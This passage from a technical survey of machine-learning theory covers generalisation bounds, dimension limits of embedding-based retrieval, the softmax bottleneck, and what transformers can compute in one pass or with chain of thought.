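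The best evidence for norm-based bounds is that norms can stay moderate while networks grow. Jiao and colleagues trained networks of 16 to 512 units per layer to solve a differential equation. The number of parameters grew 785-fold and the norm product only 3.8-fold, while the typical error fell from 1.3 to 0.1 per cent. The main evidence against these bounds comes from Nagarajan and Kolter, who found that norms grew with the amount of data, fast enough to cancel the benefit of a larger sample.

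### The algorithm's preference among perfect fits

In the linear example, the smallest-weight solution was chosen deliberately, but gradient descent reaches the same solution without an explicit requirement for small weights. Zhang and colleagues explain that if the weights start at zero, they always remain a combination of the training inputs, because every step adds a multiple of a training input. Only one such combination fits the sample perfectly, and it has the smallest sum of squares of all perfect fits. Theorists call an algorithm's tendency to reach one kind of solution over others its implicit bias.

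Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the effective class is large even if it includes only the functions that training can reach, because the same training procedure reached functions that fit the random labels. A further restriction, to functions that training reaches on real labels, is the kind that failed in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples.

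A more promising approach is to analyse the chosen function directly, as with the formulas for the linear example. Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2020 that smallest-weight linear regression can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. He and two co-authors later described such a fit as the sum of a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a spiky part, which fits the noise and has little effect on new inputs. The proofs cover linear models and some simplified networks.

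The model with smaller weights is not always the better one. Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel method exactly to images of handwritten digits. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error halved, from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent. The norm depends on how the features represent the data, so comparing norms across representations is not meaningful.

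### Wilson's case that existing theory is enough

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. He recommends combining a very flexible class of functions with a "soft inductive bias", a preference for some of the functions that does not rule out the rest. His simplest example is a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that increases with the power of x. In his tests on three regression problems, it did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial at every sample size. A Gaussian process, a kernel-based Bayesian method, also reproduced the results of the experiment with partly random CIFAR10 labels. Wilson traces double descent back to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989.

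The theory he relies on assigns each function h in a countable class a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

R(h) ≤ R_emp(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The proof is the same as for a finite class, except that each function h gets a share δP(h) of the tolerated failure probability δ. The bound then depends on the weight P(h) of the function that training returns, not on the size of the class.

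One way to assign weights is by description length, so that a function that takes C bits to describe gets a weight of roughly 2^(−C). With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that fits its training data perfectly has a risk of at most 50 per cent if it compresses to 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. The small Inception takes up about 53 million bits at 32 bits per parameter, so it would have to shrink about 1,500-fold. However, Wilson cites a refined bound of this type, a PAC-Bayes bound, which guarantees an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of parameters.

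The same formula correctly gives no guarantee when the labels are random. Recording 50,000 random choices among ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, and no code uses fewer on average. A network that reproduces all the labels therefore gets an error bound of at least 1.07, but an error rate cannot exceed 1 anyway. Unlike VC dimension, the bound distinguishes a network trained on real labels from one trained on random labels.

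Wilson also doubts that stochastic gradient descent causes the preference. He cites experiments in which full-batch gradient descent did almost as well, and others in which drawing weights at random until the training loss was low gave competitive results. He thinks the preference arises because good solutions occupy far more of the weight space than bad ones, and that this difference grows with network size. Why good solutions occupy more of the space is, in his view, an open question.

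Sterkenburg and colleagues object that Wilson's appeal to simplicity leaves out a step. Classical theorems link the simplicity of a whole class of functions to generalisation without assuming that the world is simple. But the simplicity of a single function depends on the code used to describe it, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity to good prediction without further assumptions. The PAC-Bayes bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data also have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data.

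Once someone has fixed the code, the bound is a valid guarantee for an individual network, so old theory can certify some very large models. But the bound does not explain why training on photographs produces compressible networks. It is also weak for noisy data, because if 10 per cent of labels are unavoidably wrong, a network that fits them all has a gap of at least 0.1 between risk and empirical risk, however large the sample, even if its excess risk is small.

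The missing explanation may differ between kinds of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss work by Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who attribute the success of deep networks on images to statistical regularities in natural images. They also cite Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the built-in bias of standard ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data.

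## 2018 to 2026: limits set by the length of a vector

The networks that memorised random labels had enough parameters to make their approximation error negligible, but even a very large network can be limited by the length of a vector it uses. Many search systems turn each document and each query into a single vector, called an embedding, of at most a few thousand numbers. A language model likewise condenses the preceding text into one vector before it predicts the next word. Short vectors cannot represent everything, and researchers have blamed this for failures of real models, though later work attributes many of these failures to training.

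### How many dimensions a search needs

An embedding-based search system takes the inner product of the query's vector with each document's vector and returns the k documents with the highest scores. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) examines how many dimensions d the vectors need if the system must be able to return every set of k documents out of n for some query.

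Let all vectors have length 1. For each set S, some query vector u_S must score every document in S at least 2g higher than every document outside it, where g is the margin. Then

d ≥ log(n choose k) / log(1 + 1/g).

To prove this, take two different sets S and T. Some document i is in S but not in T, and some document j is in T but not in S. The query u_S scores v_i at least 2g above v_j, while u_T scores v_j at least 2g above v_i. Adding the two inequalities gives

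(u_S − u_T)·(v_i − v_j) ≥ 4g.

The difference v_i − v_j has length at most 2, so u_S − u_T has length at least 2g. Balls of radius g around the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + g around the origin. Volume in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of the radius, so (n choose k)·g^d ≤ (1 + g)^d. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

With n = 100 documents, k = 2 and g = 0.1, there are 4,950 possible pairs. The bound is ln 4,950 / ln 11 = 8.51/2.40 = 3.55, so the vectors need at least four dimensions. With the same g, the bound is only 19 for pairs from ten billion documents. For sets of a thousand from a million documents, it is 3,296, which is close to the 4,096 dimensions of the largest embeddings in research use.

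That last figure depends on a margin that no embedding can have. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that when n is much larger than k, the guaranteed gap in scores cannot exceed about 1/√k in any number of dimensions. For k = 1,000 this limit is about 0.03, but a margin of 0.1 requires a gap of 0.2. The limit does allow g = 0.01, which lowers the bound to 1,713.

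### Four dimensions are enough for all pairs

If any positive margin will do, the number of documents doesn't matter. Give each document a different angle t on a circle, and let its vector be

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t)/√2,

which has length 1. To retrieve the documents at angles a and b, start from the function

−(1 − cos(t − a))(1 − cos(t − b)).

The function is zero at angles a and b and negative at every other angle. It expands to a constant plus a weighted sum of cos t, sin t, cos 2t and sin 2t. Rescaling the four weights to length 1 gives the query vector. Leaving out the constant shifts every score equally, so the ranking does not change and the two wanted documents come first.

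The same method can retrieve any k documents using vectors of 2k dimensions. Noga Alon and colleagues proved a closely related result in 1985, and Wang and colleagues show that the minimum number of dimensions is of order k, however many documents there are.

However, these embeddings are fragile. With 100 evenly spaced documents, the gap between a wanted and an unwanted document can be as small as 0.0000013. With a million documents, it can be about 10⁻²², which is too small for double-precision arithmetic to detect reliably. Weller and colleagues reasonably call such constructions infeasible in practice.

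Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, worked out how many dimensions a good margin requires. They measure scores from a fixed threshold of zero, which makes the best possible margin about 1/(2√k). On the order of k·log(n/k) dimensions are necessary and sufficient to come within a constant factor of that margin. For a fixed k, the dimension therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of documents, n, which helps explain why vectors of about a thousand numbers work for very large collections.

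### Why direct optimisation needed 19 dimensions

Weller and colleagues also tested the limit experimentally. They gave every document and every possible pair of documents its own freely adjustable vector, and trained these vectors directly on the test queries. This removes statistical error because there are no new queries to generalise to. For each dimension, they added documents until the trained vectors no longer ranked every pair correctly.

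Training failed at ten documents with four dimensions and at 99 with 18, so a hundred documents needed 19 dimensions. A cubic curve fitted to the results puts the limit at about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. Weller and colleagues concluded that their bound of four greatly underestimates the number of dimensions needed, and that no embedding model can solve a problem on which free vectors fail.

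The construction on the circle contradicts that conclusion. In the experiment, any correct ranking counted as a success, however small the margin, and four dimensions are enough for that. The bound of four is therefore tight by this criterion, and the whole difference between 4 and 19 comes from training. If a margin of 0.1 were required, the true minimum could be above four, and part of the difference would come from the bound being loose.

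The loss function seems to account for most of the difference. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, which uses a softmax to compare the scores of the relevant documents with those of all documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question. The sigmoid loss succeeded with close to five dimensions, the theoretical minimum when the threshold is zero, almost regardless of the number of documents.

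Bangachev and colleagues suggest an explanation. The vectors that minimise the sigmoid loss are exactly those that separate relevant from irrelevant documents, but this is not true of InfoNCE. Vectors that perfectly minimise InfoNCE could therefore still rank some documents wrongly, as with the surrogate losses for classification. The experiments do not show how much of the failure has this cause and how much comes from the optimiser stopping before it reached the minimum. They also do not show that search engines should change their loss. Weller and colleagues note that developers of text models almost never use sigmoid losses, because these losses perform worse.

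### LIMIT, a simple test that embedding models fail

Weller and colleagues turned the problem into a data set called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things a person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes X?". Exactly two documents answer each query. All the answers come from 46 documents, which form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A small version contains only those 46 documents.

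The table gives recall, the percentage of relevant documents that appear among the top results. The single-vector models have between 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions.

| Model | All documents, top 2 | All documents, top 100 | 46 documents, top 2 | 46 documents, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 | 97.7 |
| GritLM | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 | 90.5 |
| Gemini Embeddings | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 | 87.9 |
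| E5-Mistral | 1.3 | 8.3 | 29.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 Embeddings | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 | 73.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors) | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 | 99.1 |
| BM25 (word matching) | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a separate vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). It matches every query vector with the most similar vector in the document and adds up the scores. BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the query, so in effect it has one dimension for every word in the vocabulary. BM25 depends on exact wording, so replacing the listed items with synonyms cut its score on the small version by more than 89 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for Qwen3. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given the 46 documents and the queries together.

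Weller and colleagues' free vectors solved the 46-document problem with only 12 dimensions, so a model with 4,096 dimensions that fails on the same documents must have another problem. They took the low scores as evidence of a limit on dimension, partly because the scores fell when they shortened the vectors. But shortening a trained vector also discards information the model stored there, whether or not the task requires that many dimensions.

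The fine-tuning experiment also suggests that too few dimensions did not cause the poor recall. A ModernBERT model with 1,024 dimensions reached 96.5 per cent recall in the top two after training on the test queries themselves. Even with 32 dimensions it reached 85.5 per cent. When it was trained instead on similar queries about other items, its recall was 1 per cent. The network could represent nearly all the right answers, but it did not learn from other examples how to find them.

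*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also argues that dimension alone cannot explain the failures, because 2k + 1 dimensions are enough. Wang and colleagues found that simple embedding methods could overfit LIMIT and beat the reported scores of the large single-vector models.

### What the document vectors would allow

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (October 2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues measured how far existing document vectors limit search. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each query, searched for a vector that ranks the right documents first. The recall this achieves is a lower bound on the best recall the document vectors allow. Across 20 data sets, it was above 95 per cent in nearly every case, even for DistilBERT, a small model with 768 dimensions. The trained networks that turn queries into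 vectors rarely exceeded 50 per cent recall on new queries.

On LIMIT, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters ranked documents correctly for every training query but had a recall of 6.8 per cent on held-out queries, even though every relevant document had appeared in training. A fine-tuned GTE-ModernColBERT reached 99.8 per cent on the same held-out queries. On BRIGHT, a harder benchmark whose queries require reasoning, Qwen3's recall was 98 per cent on training queries and 25 per cent on new ones.

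Fitting the training queries perfectly but doing poorly on new ones looks like statistical error. The measured ceiling does not quite prove this, because it allows a separately chosen vector for every query. A single network might be unable to produce all those vectors, in which case its class would have its own approximation error. This seems unlikely to be the main cause on LIMIT, since ModernBERT came close to fitting the test queries. The success of the model with many vectors suggests that single-vector models lack a useful bias, because the task requires comparing individual words.

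Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that another fine-tuning method might narrow the gap. They also built a search task from parities, which they call contrived. A small network can solve the task perfectly, but learners cannot find that network efficiently from averages over the data.

Single vectors have a serious approximation error on some other tasks. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier work left open whether one long vector could approximate a set of short ones. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) then gave explicit queries and documents that single vectors can rank correctly only if they are exponential in size, whereas sets of vectors need only polynomial size. Since 2k dimensions suffice when no query has more than k relevant documents, some of their queries must have very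 many relevant documents, unlike the queries in LIMIT. On their benchmark, ANDOR, fine-tuning barely helped single-vector models but substantially improved multi-vector models.

### The softmax bottleneck

The last layer of a language model works much like an embedding search. The rest of the network turns the context (the text so far) into a hidden vector h of D numbers. Each of the V tokens in the vocabulary has its own vector w, and the token's score is the inner product w·h. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. D is usually a few thousand at most, while V is often 50,000 or more.

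Zhilin Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that this limits which probabilities the model can produce. The scores for C contexts form a table with C rows and V columns. This table is the product of a C × D matrix of hidden vectors and a D × V matrix of token vectors, so every row is a combination of the same D rows, and the table's rank is at most D. The log-probabilities differ from the scores only by a constant in each row, which can raise the rank by at most one. If the true log-probabilities have a rank above D + 1, the model cannot match them, however powerful its earlier layers are. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) adds that the argument covers an infinite language, because a finite set of contexts is enough to show the mismatch.

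As an example of the resulting approximation error, suppose a language has three equally common contexts, each always followed by a different token, and D = 1. Each token's score is then h times a single number for that token. Whatever h is, the token with the middle number never scores higher than both of the others, so its probability is at most 1/2. The other two tokens can have probabilities arbitrarily close to 1 in their own contexts. The Bayes risk under log-loss is zero, so the approximation error is the lowest risk the model can approach, which is (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23 nats per prediction.

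With D = 2 this error disappears. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, place the token vectors at different points on a circle. To favour one token, they point the hidden vector along that token's vector. As the hidden vector gets longer, the token's probability rises continuously from 1/V towards 1. Two dimensions are therefore enough to rank the right token first in every context and give it the right probability to any accuracy.

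The earlier construction for documents extends this to several tokens, since with 2k dimensions, for any k tokens there is a hidden vector that ranks them at the top. Godey and Artzi cite work by Ronen Basri and David Jacobs showing that the bottleneck does not limit the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The remaining approximation error is therefore in the probabilities of the many less likely tokens.

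The size of that error in real text is uncertain. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) estimated it for a model with 2.8 billion parameters and D = 2,560. The study fitted the best scores of rank 2,560 to observed next-token frequencies, with no other restriction on the hidden vectors. These scores fitted the frequencies well, and better than the trained model did, so the length of the vector explained only part of the model's error on this sample. The study does not show whether the fit would remain good with more contexts. It might not, because a table of at most 2,560 contexts can always be fitted exactly.

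### How much of the gradient reaches the hidden vector

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer also slows training. The gradient of the log-loss with respect to the scores has V numbers, one per token. Each is the token's predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the token that came next. To train the earlier layers, backpropagation multiplies this gradient by the token vectors, which reduces it to D numbers.

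In five families of models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, this step removed a component with 95 to 99 per cent of the gradient's length. The surviving component is at right angles to the lost one, so by Pythagoras's theorem it has between 14 and 31 per cent of the original length, not 1 to 5 per cent. Projecting onto a random 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 49,152-dimensional space would remove about as much, 96 per cent by the same measure. Godey and Artzi found that a projection aimed at the most important directions could keep much more.

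The measurement alone does not establish that training is inefficient, and Godey and Artzi's training experiments are better evidence. The lost component describes changes in the scores that no change in the hidden vector could produce. The remaining component still gives the exact gradient for the hidden vector, and the token vectors receive their own updates from the full gradient. Godey and Artzi compare this with an ideal in which training could adjust every score directly, which is impossible for a model with such a short hidden vector.

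### Learning to repeat one symbol

The simplest experiment uses an artificial language called SpamLang. Each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol, so after the first symbol the model only has to copy. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer with D = 576 and 106 million parameters, not counting its token vectors. They varied the vocabulary from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols.

The transformer can represent a nearly perfect solution for all these vocabularies, and the solution need not be fragile. If 131,072 token vectors of length 1 point in random directions in 576 dimensions, even the closest two are far apart. A hidden vector of length 20 that points the same way as the right token's vector would typically give that token a probability above 99.9 per cent.

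Training nevertheless got harder as the vocabulary grew. A sample from the model with 16,384 symbols repeated its symbol correctly, but with 131,072 the model switched between symbols, sometimes repeating one for a few steps, and did not converge properly at any learning rate that Godey and Artzi tried. Sharing the token vectors between the input and output layers made little difference. They attribute the failure to optimisation, since the model class contains a nearly perfect solution.

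The amount of data per symbol is a possible confound. All runs used about 41 million tokens, which Godey and Artzi describe as roughly 300 occurrences of each symbol in the largest vocabulary. With sequences of 64 tokens, those occurrences come from only about five sequences per symbol, compared with 625 for the smallest vocabulary. An ideal learner could discover the copying rule from far less data, but for this network a larger vocabulary meant both more compression of the gradient and fewer chances to learn each token's vector. Training for longer on the largest vocabulary would help to separate these two effects.

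### Runs with 2 billion parameters

Models with longer hidden vectors are usually also larger or shallower, which makes them hard to compare. Godey and Artzi avoided this problem by training eight language models with the same six-layer transformer, whose hidden vectors have 4,096 numbers. They restricted only the output layer by writing it as a product of two matrices with an inner dimension D between 32 and 4,096. Each model trained on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks for four of the models.

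| D | Score after 5 billion tokens | Score after 11 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 40.1 | 42.0 |
| 256 | 47.5 | 49.1 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| 4,096 | 48.9 | 50.8 |

The model with D = 4,096 reached the final loss of the D = 32 model after only 700 million tokens, 16 times faster. This is the most extreme comparison in the experiment, because 32 is far below the output dimension of any ordinary language model. Between D = 1,024 and D = 4,096, the final benchmark scores differed by only 0.4 points, although the validation loss still improved.

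Godey and Artzi note a possible confound, which is that the number of parameters rises from 1.8 to 2.0 billion with D. They think the effect is too large for this to explain, which is plausible. Approximation error is harder to rule out, because a smaller D also lowers the rank of the scores and so restricts what the model can represent as well as how it learns. The gap in benchmark scores between D = 32 and D = 4,096 was 8.8 points after 5 billion tokens and 8.7 after 11 billion. If the smaller output layer only slowed training, the gap should eventually close, but there was little sign of that. The runs show that a very narrow output layer hurts performance, but not how much of the harm comes from approximation error and how much from optimisation error.

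There is no easy remedy yet. Earlier designs that combine several softmax functions can raise the rank of the log-probabilities, but their gradient still passes through D numbers. Godey and Artzi tried three other approaches, all of which slowed training: pushing the columns of the output matrix towards right angles to one another, penalising updates that differ from the full gradient, and sending the gradient back by a different route.

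## 2020 to 2026: what a transformer can compute in one pass and with written steps

The number of layers in a transformer, like the length of its vectors, can limit what it computes. The network applies the same number of layers before producing each token, however long the prompt is, but some problems seem to need more consecutive steps as the input grows. Theorists have made this precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits. Their theorems cover a single pass through the network and concern exact answers on inputs of unlimited length, so drawing conclusions about risk from them takes some care.

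### Circuits of fixed depth

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates a signal can pass through in a row, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another. Each circuit reads inputs of only one length, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n.

AC⁰ contains the problems that such families can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates when the depth is the same for every n and the size grows no faster than some power of n. AND and OR gates may read any number of inputs. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

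Parity is in TC⁰. With constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least k of the n bits are ones. For each odd k, the circuit uses two of these tests to check whether exactly k bits are ones, and an OR gate combines the results. The depth does not depend on n. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that parity is not in AC⁰. TC⁰ also contains multiplication, division and sorting, so it is less restrictive than "constant depth" may suggest.

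### From a transformer to a circuit

Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that no single transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length if each position may read from only one other position. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, allowed any form of attention and proved that TC⁰ circuits can compute anything a fixed-depth transformer computes in one pass. They assumed logarithmic precision, meaning that for an input of n tokens, the vector at each position uses at most c·log₂ n bits for some constant c. This is enough to store a count or a position in the text, but not the whole text.

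A vector this short has at most n^c possible values, so a circuit can contain a lookup table for any function of it. The table has one AND gate for each possible value, which outputs 1 only when the vector has that value. It also has one OR gate for each output bit, which takes its inputs from the AND gates for the values where that bit should be 1. Including the NOT gates, the table has depth three. With n = 1,000 and c = 2, the vector has about 20 bits and the table about a million gates.

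The circuit for one transformer layer carries out these steps for all positions at once:

1. For each pair of positions, a lookup table computes the attention score from the two vectors.
2. For each position, an adding circuit sums its n scores.
3. For each pair, a lookup table divides the score by that sum and multiplies the result by the vector at the other position.
4. For each position, an adding circuit sums the n weighted vectors.
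5. A lookup table combines the results with the position's old vector to give its new one.

The additions need majority gates, because AC⁰ circuits cannot add up n numbers. Each layer uses three tables of depth 3 and two additions of depth a, so its depth is 9 + 2a. The input table adds another 3, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)L, which does not depend on n. The tables are large, but their size is a power of n.

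Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that an algorithm with very little memory can print the circuit for each input length n. Without such a condition, called uniformity, a circuit family could have an unrelated answer built in for each length, and so could solve problems that no algorithm can.

If the precision stays constant as the input grows, attention cannot average accurately over a long text, and the transformer can compute only functions in AC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these results and reports that both bounds are essentially tight. If the vectors may have more entries as the input grows, transformers can compute everything in AC⁰ with constant precision and everything in TC⁰ with logarithmic precision.

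### Which limits are proved

One pass has been proven to stay within TC⁰, but claims that a given problem lies outside TC⁰ are usually conjectures, because mathematicians have few methods for proving that threshold circuits cannot do something. The table lists some problems that a transformer cannot solve exactly at all lengths in one pass, with the assumption each result needs.

| Problem | Assumption |
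|---|---|
| Parity, with constant precision | None |
| Deciding whether a planning problem has a solution | None |
| Computing the permanent of a matrix | None |
| Tracking five objects through n shuffles | TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ |
| Deciding whether a directed graph has a path between two points | TC⁰ is smaller than NL |
| Deciding whether a given grammar generates a given string | TC⁰ is smaller than P |
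| Deciding whether a logical formula can be true | TC⁰ is smaller than NP |

NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate reads at most two inputs and the depth grows like log n, where n is the input length. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. NL is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with logarithmic memory if it may guess.

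The result for planning needs no assumption because general planning is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory, while uniform TC⁰ circuits need only logarithmic memory, which provably solves fewer problems. In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal needed an assumption for the permanent, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. Eric Allender had proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside a more strictly uniform version of TC⁰, and David Chiang has since placed transformers in that version, which removes the assumption.

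Most experts expect the other classes to differ from TC⁰ too, but *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) still described even the question of whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ as open.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) avoids circuits and gives the first unconditional lower bound for decoder-only transformers, the kind behind most language models, at any fixed depth. A transformer with L layers fails to apply several functions in sequence when the number of attention heads, times the vector length, times the bits of precision, is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is the input length in tokens. For a single layer in which this product is 10,000, the theorem applies only to inputs of at least 10⁶⁴ tokens.

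The circuit bounds imply less than some accounts claim. They don't rule out multi-digit addition, since even AC⁰ circuits can add two n-digit numbers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, nevertheless gives it as an example of what fixed-depth transformers cannot compute. If a trained model gets long sums wrong, its class may still contain a network that gets them right. Similarly, transformers with logarithmic precision can compute parity, but training often fails to find a network that does.

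### Adding written steps

With chain of thought, a transformer writes a token, then runs again on the text with that token added. Each token adds another pass, so the number of consecutive steps is no longer fixed. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the number of written tokens affects what a transformer can compute. The table combines their results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. The results are for logarithmic precision except where stated.

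| Written steps on an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine can solve |

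Logarithmically many written steps add little to what a transformer can compute because there are few possible chains. With two symbols and 3·log₂ n steps, there are only n³ chains. A constant-depth circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether the transformer would have written each token after the tokens before it. If the transformer always writes its top-scoring token, exactly one chain passes, and its last token is the answer.

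The results for longer chains come from simulating a Turing machine, a standard model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer uses these tokens to work out the symbol under the machine's head, instead of storing the tape. It adds up the past moves to get the head's position, finds the last earlier step at which the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote at that step.

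This lookup is awkward because attention computes averages. After i steps, the transformer has the head's position x divided by i, while positions from earlier steps are divided by other numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation. Rescaling the pair (x/i, 1/i) to a fixed length gives a vector that depends only on x, so the vectors from two steps match if and only if the head was in the same position at both.

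Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce a transformer's t written steps in roughly t² + n² time, since each new token may attend to all the earlier ones. A transformer that writes polynomially many steps can therefore solve only problems that are solvable in polynomial time. The transformer's simulation of a Turing machine uses idealised attention, which averages only over the top-scoring positions, and layers that can normalise selected parts of a vector. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary softmax attention with logarithmic precision can also simulate any Turing machine when the number of steps is unlimited.

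Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that transformers can keep solving more problems as they are allowed more written steps. For any ε > 0, there are problems they can solve with a number of steps that grows like n^(1+ε), but not with a number proportional to n. The same holds when starting from larger step counts. Unlike most entries in the table of limits, this result needs no unproved assumption.

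The proof starts from the simulations. A Turing machine can do in t³ time whatever a transformer does in t steps. The machine can solve more problems in t⁹ time than in t³, and a transformer can reproduce all of them in t⁹ steps, so a transformer can solve more problems in t⁹ steps than in t. Adding filler symbols to the input then reduces the exponent from 9 to just above 1. The filler makes a given number of steps smaller relative to the input's length, so if n^1.01 steps solved nothing new compared with n, n^1.02 steps would solve nothing new either. Repeating this argument would eventually contradict the result for n⁹.

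These theorems describe transformers with suitable weights, which training may not find. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites a theorem by Kraus and colleagues about generalising from short inputs to longer ones. In their learning model, a transformer with chain of thought can learn only problems in TC⁰ this way. A failure on longer inputs caused by this limit isn't approximation error, because the model class contains a network that solves the problem at every length.

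### The hypothesis class of a deployed system

The circuit limit therefore applies to a single pass. A deployed language model usually writes intermediate text, and often runs programs or looks things up. In the excess risk decomposition, its hypothesis class is the set of functions the network can compute using the steps and tools it is allowed. The same network can have a large approximation error when it must answer immediately, but none when it can write a few thousand tokens first. The class is still limited, because a real system has a maximum text length and limited computation.

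In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof in circuit theory that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. The result means that polynomial-size circuits of additions and multiplications cannot compute the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound on the size of circuits for the permanent as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), which grows faster than any power of n. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Anthropic's paper lists its model Claude as the only author and comes with 73,000 lines of computer-checked proof.

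Even at a few tokens per line, a language model needs hundreds of thousands of passes to write a proof of this length, and each pass can use the output of earlier ones, so the theorems about one pass don't apply. The new result concerns algebraic circuits, so it doesn't settle whether the assumptions in the table of limits are true, and P versus NP remains open.

### From a failing input to a floor on risk

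Suppose the inputs determine the right answers, so the Bayes risk is zero. For each function f in the class F, let E_f be a set of inputs on which f has a loss of at least c. Then R(f) is at least c·P(E_f), where P(E_f) is the probability of drawing an input from that set. It follows that

approximation error ≥ c · inf P(E_f),

with the infimum taken over all f in F. The floor on risk is the probability of the inputs that must fail times the loss on them. When different functions fail on different inputs, the floor depends on the function whose failures are rarest.

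On exclusive-or, different perceptrons fail on different pairs, but the failing pair always has probability 1/4, so the formula gives the familiar lower bound of 1/4 under 0/1 loss.

A typical impossibility theorem proves only that E_f is never empty. If the input is a string of 100 uniformly random bits and a network fails on just one string, its 0–1 risk is 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31). Even if the network gives the right answer for that string a probability of one in a million, its log-loss there is 13.8, which adds about 10^(−29) to the expected log-loss.

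The theorems also concern all input lengths together. If a problem is outside TC⁰, threshold circuits of any fixed depth, with size bounded by any fixed power of the input length n, must fail at infinitely many lengths, but these may all be longer than anything a user will enter. There are finitely many inputs up to any given length, so a large enough network can represent any function of them as a lookup table. He, Fan and colleagues point out that, for this reason, a limit on accuracy makes sense only once both the depth and the rate at which the size may grow are fixed. The lookup table is impractical, since 100-bit inputs already need 2¹⁰⁰ entries. For a real system, it is more useful to ask how large a network the task needs at the lengths that occur.

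### A task on which one pass can only guess

For some tasks, failing on one input implies failing on most inputs. He, Fan and colleagues study the group A₅, which consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Given a sequence of n of these rearrangements, g₁, …, g_n, the task is to name the rearrangement that results from applying them in order. This task is complete for NC¹, so a transformer can solve it in one pass at all lengths only if TC⁰ equals NC¹.

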